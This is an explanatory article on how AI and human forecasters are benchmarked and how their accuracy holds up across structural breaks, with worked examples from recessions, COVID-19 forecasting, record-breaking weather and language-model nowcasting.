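# Testing AI Forecasters Across Structural Breaks

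## How machine forecasters are tested, and what a structural break is

A machine forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for future events, or a probability distribution for a future number such as next month's inflation rate. Researchers test these systems by asking them many questions, waiting for the outcomes, and averaging the errors. By late 2026, the best systems had average scores close to those of the best human forecasters.

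Any such average reflects the period in which the test ran. In a calm period, when the process behind the outcomes is stable, a forecaster can do well by extending the recent past. That works badly after a pandemic, a war, a financial crisis or a policy reversal has upset the pattern, which is when people most want forecasts. If nearly all the questions in a test come from stable times, a good average score may reveal little about how the forecaster will do in the next crisis. Whether real tests are that calm is an empirical question. In his July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander called the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart, but added that there is less evidence on "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events."

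### The systems and the two ways of testing them

The oldest machine forecasters are statistical models. An analyst chooses an equation, fits its coefficients to past data and uses it to predict future values. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works from text instead. Its developers train it on a large body of writing that ends at a date called the training cutoff, and users then ask it for forecasts in ordinary language.

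Most of the systems near the top of current rankings are language models with search tools and a good deal of additional software. The leading entry on one benchmark, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final probability. Alexander asked a comparable product from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

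The machinery built around a model seems to improve its forecasts. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament of about fifty questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, a specialized system from the company Preseen came third, according to Alexander. An in-house Metaculus bot that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions (Metaculus, 2026). The two systems may have used different underlying models, so the machinery may not explain the whole gap.

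These designs also respond differently to a crisis. A statistical model's coefficients reflect the old pattern until someone refits it. A language model without search can use only what people wrote before its training cutoff. A system with search can use current news, but it can still give that news too little weight relative to older information.

A tester can examine any of them in two ways. A live test uses questions whose answers nobody has yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that this rules out training contamination, since no model can have been trained on an outcome that doesn't exist yet. But the tester has to wait for results and has less control over the subject matter. Testing how a system handles a bank run, for example, requires waiting for one to happen. A backtest asks the system to forecast, as of a past date (the as-of date), events whose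 outcomes are already known. The tester can choose September 2008 or February 2020 and have results the same day, but risks leakage, in which information from after the as-of date reaches the forecaster and improves its score.

Both methods need a number for how wrong a forecast was. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a forecast of 80%:

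- if the event happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it does not, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by answering 80% and 0.20 by answering 100%. Some other proper rules penalize confident misses far more heavily.

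### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Most of the evidence comparing machines with skilled people comes from two live benchmarks. One is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its "dataset" questions are generated from templates using published time series from ACLED (armed conflict), FRED and DBnomics (economics), Yahoo! Finance (markets) and Wikipedia. Its "market" questions come from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The human baselines are forecasts by members of the public and by superforecasters, Tetlock's name for a small group of people with proven forecasting skill.

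*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the index ForecastBench uses to report accuracy. An infallible oracle would score 100, and a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happened and a 31.1% chance to events that all failed to happen. These examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), which can be used to convert index scores back to Brier scores. In October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems scored 68.8, both equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, or about 0.138. Harford notes that even the top scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

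The other benchmark, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), consists of a leaderboard of AI models on a fixed prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, and human baselines. The main tournament repeats every four months. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A new question opened every two hours, and bots had an hour and a half to answer it. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see them.

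To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. On yes-or-no questions, it takes each team's median probability. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 49% and the professionals 60%, the bots score about −20 on that question. The site rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so bots avoid the penalty for their very worst numeric answers.

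### Where the comparison stood in late 2026

In July 2026, several systems caught up with the superforecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that any difference in accuracy was too small to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests the hypothesis that each system is as accurate as the superforecasters. It reports one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. P-values this large mean only that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

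The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so people and machines answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, also objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the market questions are really database lookups.

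FutureEval avoids the first problem because both sides answer the same questions in the same weeks. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This is equivalent to the professionals giving the true outcome a 60% probability where the bots gave it 59.8%. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly three points for the summer gap, so the data are compatible with a true lead of five points for either side. In the individual summer rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

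The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), dated 17 September, reported the first AI win in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. This must have been the summer Cup, since people took the first two places in spring and Metaculus (2026) lists the fall Cup as running until 1 January 2027. A bot named laertes led the summer standings on 20 August with 661 points to 621 for the best human, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. One contest over about fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

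These results support the claim that machines and human forecasters are roughly equal on the kinds of question these tests contain, but not yet the claim that machines are better. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. Alexander's next task is to find out how that success decays on less traditional ones. Crises are one place to look for this decay, which requires defining what counts as a crisis.

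### What a break does to a forecaster

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes, so that relations learned from the past stop holding. The simplest model of one has a constant and some noise:

y = mean + noise

Let y be the number of armed clashes on some border each month. For years the mean is 10, and the noise averages zero with a standard deviation of 2. Then, on an unannounced date, the mean jumps to 16 and stays there. A forecaster fitted to the old data keeps predicting 10. The table uses the same six draws of noise for both means.

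| Month | Noise | Clashes, mean 10 | Error of a forecast of 10 | Clashes, mean 16 | Error of a forecast of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 11 | +1 | 17 | +7 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | 14 | +4 |
| 3 | +3 | 13 | +3 | 19 | +9 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 | +6 |
| 5 | −3 | 7 | −3 | 13 | +3 |
| 6 | +1 | 11 | +1 | 17 | +7 |
| Average | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 | +6 |

Before the break, the errors cancel out and their average square is 4. Afterward, every error has the same sign and the average square is 40, with 36 coming from the jump and 4 from the noise. More months of data do not help a forecaster that never updates, and they do not help much if it updates by averaging its whole history. With 60 months before the break and six after, that average has risen only to about 10.5.

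Forecasts on yes-or-no questions get worse by just as much. If the noise follows a bell curve, the right answer to "Will there be more than 14 clashes next month?" is 2.3% under the old mean and 84% under the new one. A forecaster who answers 2.3% can expect a Brier score of 0.02 under the old mean but 0.80 under the new one, which is more than three times worse than always answering 50%. If a benchmark contained thirty questions about this border, the forecaster would fail most of them for the same reason. It therefore makes sense to treat an episode, meaning one crisis and all the questions it affects, as a single unit of evidence.

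A no-change baseline, which repeats last month's count as its forecast, does worse in calm months than the forecaster stuck at 10. Its expected squared error is 8 against 4, because it carries each month's noise into the next forecast. In the first month of the break, it misses about as badly as any other forecaster. Its expected error returns to 8 from the second month on, and it averages 14 over the six months after the break, against 40 for the stuck forecaster. Over all 66 months, 60 calm and six after the break, the stuck forecaster still has the lower average error, 7.3 against 8.5. Anyone who chose between them by that average would pick the forecaster that does much worse after the break.

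Real systems are more flexible than a fixed number, but some are explicitly advised to lean toward the old pattern. In its published standard prompt, Metaculus tells its in-house bots to favor the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time." This is sound advice for an ordinary season, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved No, but at a structural break it pushes forecasts toward the old mean. Many of the stronger bots come from outside developers who write their own prompts, so Metaculus's wording doesn't show how the leading bots would behave.

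The same doubt applies to human track records. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI built them when technical progress was the main driver, and that politics, economics and culture now matter more. These forecasters' methods for extrapolating technical trends either do not apply to political change or give the wrong answer.

### Breaks, rare events and surprises

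Breaks, rare events and surprises are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A break is a change in the process. A rare event is an unlikely draw from a process that has not changed. If the mean is still 10, for example, a month with more than 14 clashes occurs about once in 44 months. A surprise is an outcome that had a low probability in the crowd forecast, meaning the price on a prediction market or the pooled judgment of human forecasters. It can occur whether or not the process has changed.

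Each can occur without the others. If a government announces months ahead that it will drop a currency peg on 1 March, traders may put the chance at 95%. Nobody is surprised when it happens, but every relation estimated under the peg may now be wrong. A direct hit on a particular city by a major hurricane is rare, but two days beforehand, a crowd that can see the storm's track may call it likely. The AI victory in the summer Metaculus Cup was at least a mild surprise, since forecasters on the site had given it a 15% chance. It can be explained without a break, because bots had been closing the gap for a year and events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

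The distinction matters because the forecaster should go back to predicting 10 after a rare event but move to 16 after a break. After a surprise, it should recheck the reasoning that produced the low probability, though it may find that the reasoning was fine.

While events are unfolding, a break and a rare event can produce exactly the same data. Suppose breaks like the one on the border begin in one month out of a hundred, and the latest monthly count is 15. That count is about 20 times as likely under a mean of 16 as under a mean of 10, which raises the probability of a break from 1% to about 17%. A forecaster who raised the forecast to 16 at this point would be wrong five times in six. A second month at 15 raises the probability to about 80%, but by then a month of decisions has already passed. This calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the size of the jump, the spread of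 the noise and the frequency of breaks, which are all guesses in a real crisis. The definition adds a further delay by requiring a break to be lasting. A two-month spike that fades doesn't qualify, and forecasters need data from later months to tell it from a break.

A surprise is easier to identify because the crowd's probability is recorded before the outcome, but identifying one does not reveal its cause. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year. AI then solved one. That result alone could be the one time in twenty that an event with a sound 5% forecast happens. But Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction look more like the right-hand column of the table than like bad luck. Those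 errors could have occurred either because the process changed or because the forecasters had the wrong mean from the start.

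## How forecasters fared when past crises began

Forecasters with good records in calm times have usually made much larger errors when a crisis began. Crises are harder for everyone to predict, so larger errors alone do not prove a loss of skill. Forecasters have kept their skill if they still beat a simple alternative, such as predicting no change, on the same questions. By that standard the record is mixed, and in weather forecasting the conclusion reversed when researchers changed the scoring.

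### Recessions

Economists have left a long record of forecasts made before recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts of annual growth with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Its main source is the consensus, an average of private-sector forecasts that Consensus Economics collects every month. The paper defines a recession as a year in which output fell. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years (12%) were recessions. In the table, a recession counts as foreseen if the consensus growth forecast was below zero.

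| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 |

For 88.1% of country-years, the consensus forecast from April of the previous year was right about whether output would fall. A forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been right for 88.3%, so the consensus's accuracy doesn't show any ability to predict recessions.

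The economists had cut their forecasts for 134 of the 153 recessions by October of the year before, but the cuts were far too small. One cut tended to follow another, which suggests that they could have made larger cuts sooner. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts did about as badly, missing 147 recessions in April, while the consensus missed 148. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference.

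Economists missed booms as well. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, the consensus was about 1.5 percentage points too low. Optimism would only make forecasts too high, but a habit of keeping them close to normal can explain errors in both directions.

Counting only forecasts below zero is a little unfair to the economists. If the consensus is 1% growth and the typical error is two points, the implied chance of a recession is about 31%, but the table would still count the forecast as a miss. An average also doesn't show how much forecasters disagreed. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey from early December 2007, three of 52 economists predicted at least two quarters of contraction in the United States and four more predicted at least one quarter, according to Econbrowser's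 *Who's Forecasting a (Technical*) Recession?* One survey isn't enough to tell whether those seven were skilled or habitually pessimistic.

In the spring before a recession, forecasters predicted almost the same growth on average as in any other year, about 3% for advanced economies and 4.5% for emerging ones. Their forecasts gave hardly any indication of which economies were about to shrink.

### Onset, continuation and recovery

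The first and last rows of the table describe different tasks. In April of the year before a recession, economists had to forecast its onset, the move from calm into crisis. By October of the recession year, the fall in output was usually well under way, and they mostly had to recognize it. Continuation means that a crisis lasts into the next period, and recovery means that it ends. A no-change baseline gets every continuation right and misses every onset and recovery.

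War shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose 10 of 100 countries are at war, each war has a 95% chance of lasting another month, and each peaceful country has a 0.5% chance of entering one. In an average month, 9.5 wars continue, half a war ends and a little under half a war begins. Someone who forecasts no change everywhere will be right for about 99% of the countries but will miss every outbreak.

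The start of a war is harder to predict than continued fighting for two reasons. First, last month's fighting is a strong clue to next month's, but a country at peace has no recent fighting to extrapolate from, so forecasters have to rely on indirect signs such as protests or troop movements. Second, outbreaks are so rare that even good signs produce mostly false alarms. If a sign raises the monthly risk tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, 19 of 20 alarms will still be wrong. A conflict forecaster can therefore have an excellent average score and be of little use to anyone trying to prevent a war.

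### Epidemic waves

The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually good test, because dozens of teams filed forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcomes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts collected them in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and combined them into an ensemble forecast. The Hub also ran a no-change baseline, whose central forecast repeated the latest week's count and whose range was based on the size of past weekly changes.

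The ensemble forecast COVID-19 deaths well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. It used the weighted interval score, which penalizes ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time.

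The forecasts did worse in the four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some places, including North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan the ranges contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The ensemble's accuracy fell when the trend changed, but its four-week forecasts still beat the baseline, a forecast of no change, in every week of the study.

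Case counts were much harder to forecast. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level. The researchers used estimates of how fast the virus was spreading to sort each state's weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most teams did worst in rising phases and next worst in falling ones. When a wave peaked, many were still predicting increases.

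In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, the ensemble had its worst scores of the whole period, and in most places the outcome fell outside the 95% range at every horizon. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month.

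The baseline always predicted a flat trend, so it was bound to be wrong in a rising wave. It still beat most teams in both rising and falling phases because its ranges were wider. Those teams' overconfidence hurt their scores more than their knowledge of the trend helped. Two forecasters, the ensemble and a machine-learning entry called LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in all four phases. But LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record excludes the Delta and Omicron waves.

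Lopez and colleagues measured each phase against the baseline's average over all phases, so part of the gap arises because rising weeks are harder for any forecaster. The Hub opened in April 2020, after the pandemic had already upset the old pattern, so its record covers the onset of new waves but not of the pandemic itself.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting has far more data. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. Record-breaking weather is therefore a natural test of whether AI models can forecast events more extreme than those in their training data. It tests how they handle rare events more than structural breaks, though, because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same when a record is broken.

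In August 2025, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues) reported that AI models failed this test. The final version was published in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The researchers found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017 for every land location and calendar month, then collected every case in 2020 that exceeded them. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can set records at many neighboring locations, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

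Over the whole of 2020, most of the AI models tested were more accurate than HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But for record-breaking weather, HRES beat all of them at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018.

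Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found something similar with storms. They trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it then could not forecast Category 5 storms, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) recounts. The 2026 paper's own result is more hopeful. The longest and most intense rainstorms were withheld from a different AI model, which still generated storms well into the missing range, although generating plausible storms is easier than forecasting a particular one.

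The main objection to the test of weather records is that developers trained the AI models to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of all likely outcomes. HRES instead produces a single simulation of the atmosphere, which can be as extreme as real weather.

For example, suppose a simulation's temperatures have the same spread as real temperatures and a correlation of 0.8 with them. If temperature is measured in standard deviations from normal, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 0.8 times the simulated value.

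| Forecast | Average squared error, all days | Average squared error, days 3 standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation itself | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 times the simulation | 0.36 | 1.40 |

Both forecasts contain the same information, but the second scores better overall and much worse on extreme days. The first will therefore score better in a test that includes only days when a record was broken.

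Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they counted false alarms as well as misses and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecasts, not the observations, exceeded the old record. HRES still outperformed the AI models. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast, one of those AI models, beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time when the models were scored on how well their output could perform after an ideal statistical correction. A forecaster working in real time does not have an ideal correction, so this result is more about the information in the forecasts than their usefulness as issued.

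In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by comparing full probability forecasts. They tested two newer AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on 2022 land temperatures against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting points. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 23% better than the ensemble's for moderately extreme heat (the hottest tenth of past values) and 24% better for records. WeatherGen's was 16% better for moderately extreme heat and 21% better for records.

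Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%. Much of that gap therefore came from the ensemble's ranges being too narrow. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores on records than either AI model.

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to share the weakness they found, because those models learn from the same historical data. That expectation now looks wrong for heat. The evidence for cold and wind is more limited, and Wessel and colleagues tested only one year. They also defined records against 1979–2017, so some of the 2022 "records" may not have exceeded everything in the newer models' training data.

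AI models have had mixed results on storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 tropical cyclones, reports that operational AI models outperformed the physics ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe. Zhang and colleagues noted in a May 2026 presentation that earlier AI models predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models but intensity worse. These findings don't contradict the result on Category 5 storms, which came from testing a model whose training data included nothing comparable.

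### Language models in economic shocks

Researchers have tested language models on economic data in real time, but have not yet isolated a structural break. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, asked four models with web search to estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official figures came out. Economists call estimates of the current or just-ended period nowcasts. The official releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. The score gives more weight to indicators whose surprises move share prices, and is zero for a forecaster that matches the consensus of professional economists.

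GPT-5, the best of the four, scored +0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three scored below zero. The models did well on production and housing and badly on prices and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Zhao and colleagues did not score stable and unstable months separately. Also, nowcasting is closer to recognizing a change than to forecasting its onset.

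Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, compared automated trading during a market shock and a calmer period. A language model turned news and company filings into numerical signals, such as how positive the news was and how much the sources disagreed. A separate program, trained on data from 2023 and 2024, used these signals to trade 21 stocks. Yang tested the program on the first half of 2025, when US tariffs disrupted the markets, and on the calmer second half. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which measure return per unit of risk.

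| Information available to the program | Tariff shock, first half of 2025 | Calmer market, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.010 | 0.809 |
| Prices and news signals | −0.411 | 1.001 |
| Prices and economy-wide indicators | −0.007 | 1.099 |
| All of these | −0.267 | 1.038 |

Yang suggests that news about individual companies is useful in ordinary times but becomes noise when a single economy-wide risk drives every stock. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each figure is an average of five training runs, and no difference in the shock period was statistically significant. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.42 lower with the news signals, but the standard deviation among the runs that used them was 0.69. All five runs also traded through the same market history, so the results cover only one episode.

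It is also unclear how valid the signals were to begin with. Yang chose the language model's instructions because they worked best in January 2025, when a measure of how well the signals ranked future returns was +0.104. In February it was −0.044. The shock may have begun to change the market, or the instructions may have fitted January's noise. One shock isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Simulations can supply more shocks, and in some of them stronger language models do worse than weaker ones when growth reverses.

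### Forecasts of AI progress

Human and machine forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. They gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, and when it solved one in November 2026, that forecast received a Brier score of 0.90. A 20% forecast would have scored 0.64, which is still poor.

Alexander cites Ben Todd's long list of failed AI forecasts as evidence that such misses recur every year. But a list of failures doesn't show how many forecasts were right, and Alexander notes that some experts deny there is a problem.

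Some evidence also favors the experts. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from six years earlier in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. The review's overall verdict was that the researchers had got the pace "just right," but it came too early to cover the progress that more recent forecasts missed.

If the underestimates are as regular as Alexander reports, forecasters have been too slow to learn from them. Someone whose forecasts have been too low several years in a row can raise the next one without knowing why the earlier ones were low. The case also suggests that agreement is an unreliable check, because people and machines that share a method or sources can all be wrong together. The AI weather models similarly tended to miss the same records.

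### Markets in which flexible models gained

Some forecasters have increased their advantage under stress. Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, forecast the returns of six US-traded funds covering the broad stock market, technology, fossil fuels, renewable energy and utilities. They started with a linear model that predicts each fund's return from the recent returns of all six and allows for frequent extreme moves. They then trained a neural network to find patterns in the linear model's errors.

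The combination beat conventional linear models on out-of-sample data, and the gains were larger during the COVID-19 crisis and the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This is direct evidence that complex models can be useful in crises as well as in calm markets.

A flexible model's forecasts can get worse even as its advantage over a linear model grows. If a crisis raises the linear model's error from 10 to 20 and the flexible model's from 9 to 15, the flexible model's advantage grows from 10% to 25% while its own error rises by two thirds. The flexible model is still the better choice of the two, but anyone deciding whether to trust either model needs to know how large its errors are.

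*Electricity Market Predictability* (Cai, Li and Wang, 2025) tested 15 forecasting models, and four ways of combining them, on the Singapore electricity market, using 619 predictors and daily data from 2003 to 2023. The squared errors of the three best individual models were 37% to 38% lower than those of a benchmark based on past prices. One of the combinations, which favors models whose predictions differ from one another, forecast well both before and after the 2021 energy crisis. Earlier studies of electricity prices had found that forecast accuracy fell sharply during and after crises.

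However, Cai and colleagues found that this market's predictability varied. It was higher when the market was volatile or rising strongly, and it probably shifted to a new level around events such as the US–China trade war and the war in Ukraine. Their tests most often placed a structural break in September 2021, at the start of the energy crisis. The relations between prices and their predictors changed, but the best combination still forecast well. The researchers kept adding new data to the models' history, so the models had a chance to learn the new relations.

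### What helps skill carry over

The speed of updating partly explains these results. The economists in the recession study revised their forecasts in the right direction, but not quickly enough. Language models can update much faster. Zhao and colleagues describe how GPT-5's estimate of US inflation for March jumped from about 2.7% to about 3% within hours on 8 April 2026, then stayed close to the figure the government later released. A report of falling gasoline stocks and Federal Reserve minutes containing warnings about inflation both came out that day. The researchers matched the jump to these releases afterward, so they are a likely but not certain cause.

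Reacting quickly helps only if the forecaster moves in the right direction and by the right amount. In a second round in July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured how far Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from the consensus. The model's predicted surprises averaged 0.97, compared with 0.62 for the actual surprises, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model, including one that checked the others' work, predicted surprises of 0.26 on average and got the direction right 54% of the time. The team was the only version to beat the consensus (+0.020, against −0.080 for the model alone), partly because it reacted less.

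Resemblance to earlier events also matters, even if those events happened elsewhere. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could because similar weather had occurred in other regions. The model that failed on Category 5 storms had no storms of similar strength, from any region, in its training data. When researchers trained a model of the same kind on data that included very strong storms, its forecasts of them improved substantially. A tester should therefore check whether a break that is new to one place has happened elsewhere before.

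A third influence is whether the data contain an early sign of the change. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 18 of 28 models beat the baseline on deaths, compared with 7 of 22 on cases. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so teams forecasting deaths could use case counts to anticipate a wave. The usual health data gave no such early sign for cases. Genetic data may help provide one. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2023) describes a model that used the spread of new variants, among other data, and consistently beat the CDC's ensemble.

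Forecasts of deaths were more accurate because the infections behind many of those deaths had already happened. For the same reason, the forecasts were less useful for deciding how to stop a wave.

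## Checking whether a benchmark is mostly calm

An audit of a benchmark starts by splitting a forecaster's average score in two:

average score = (1 − s) × calm score + s × break score

Here s is the share of questions affected by a structural break. The calm and break scores are the forecaster's average Brier scores on the two kinds of question. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.08 on calm questions and 0.60 on break questions, and B scores 0.09 and 0.30.

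| Share of break questions (s) | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 0.090 | A |
| 1% | 0.085 | 0.092 | A |
| 3.2% | 0.097 | 0.097 | Tie |
| 5% | 0.106 | 0.101 | B |
| 10% | 0.132 | 0.111 | B |

A ranks first until s passes about 3.2%. That threshold is A's lead on calm questions divided by the sum of the two leads, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.30). In a round of 500 questions, that is about 16 questions, and a single crisis could produce that many.

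The smaller a lead is, the fewer break questions it takes to erase it. The best human and machine scores on ForecastBench in October 2026 differed by about 0.0006 in Brier terms. If that were the gap on calm questions, and the trailing side were better by 0.30 on break questions, one break question in 500 would erase the lead.

A tester has to score the calm and break groups separately, because the average and s are still not enough to work out the break score. Take a forecaster with an average of 0.097 on a test where s is 2%. Its break score must be 0.44 if its calm score is 0.090, but about 0.69 if its calm score is 0.085.

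### Estimating the share of break questions

Benchmarks rarely label their questions as calm or break, so an auditor has to estimate s from indirect signs. One sign is how often a no-change baseline is right. If it is right on 95% of questions, only 5% of the answers depended on any change, and some of those changes will have been noise.

The no-change answer is "no" for "Will the government fall by June?" but "yes" for "Will this swimmer still hold the record?", so someone has to read each question to tell which answer means no change. A rough shortcut is to use the share of questions that resolved No. That share was 67% in Metaculus's spring tournament and 73% in *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), which uses 150 markets from the US prediction exchange Kalshi.

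An even simpler baseline gives every question the same probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) sets that probability to the actual share of Yes answers among about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after mid-2025. This baseline scored 0.216. Four Claude models, given only the question and no search, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of only 11% to 15%. Systems with search should do better, but any published score is easier to judge alongside this baseline.

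The auditor can also count the questions on which the crowd was badly wrong. Even a good crowd has some misses. If it has many more than its prices imply, breaks are a more likely explanation, especially if the extra misses share a date and a cause.

This count is useful for estimating s but not for choosing test questions. If a tester defines break questions as the ones the crowd missed, the crowd will do badly on them by construction, and so will any machine that follows the crowd.

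*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, reports that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. This is good evidence that much of the benchmark is easy, but weaker evidence that it is calm, because an unforeseen break causes the largest errors where the crowd was nearly certain.

Horizons matter because a break can only surprise a forecaster if it begins between the forecast and the outcome. If breaks begin in one month out of a hundred, the chance that one begins is 0.2% within a week, 11% within a year and 70% within ten years. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses horizons from seven days to ten years for questions based on data series. But the benchmark opened in July 2024, so no three-year forecast can come due before July 2027. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't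 Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved by April 2026 leaned toward the shortest horizons.

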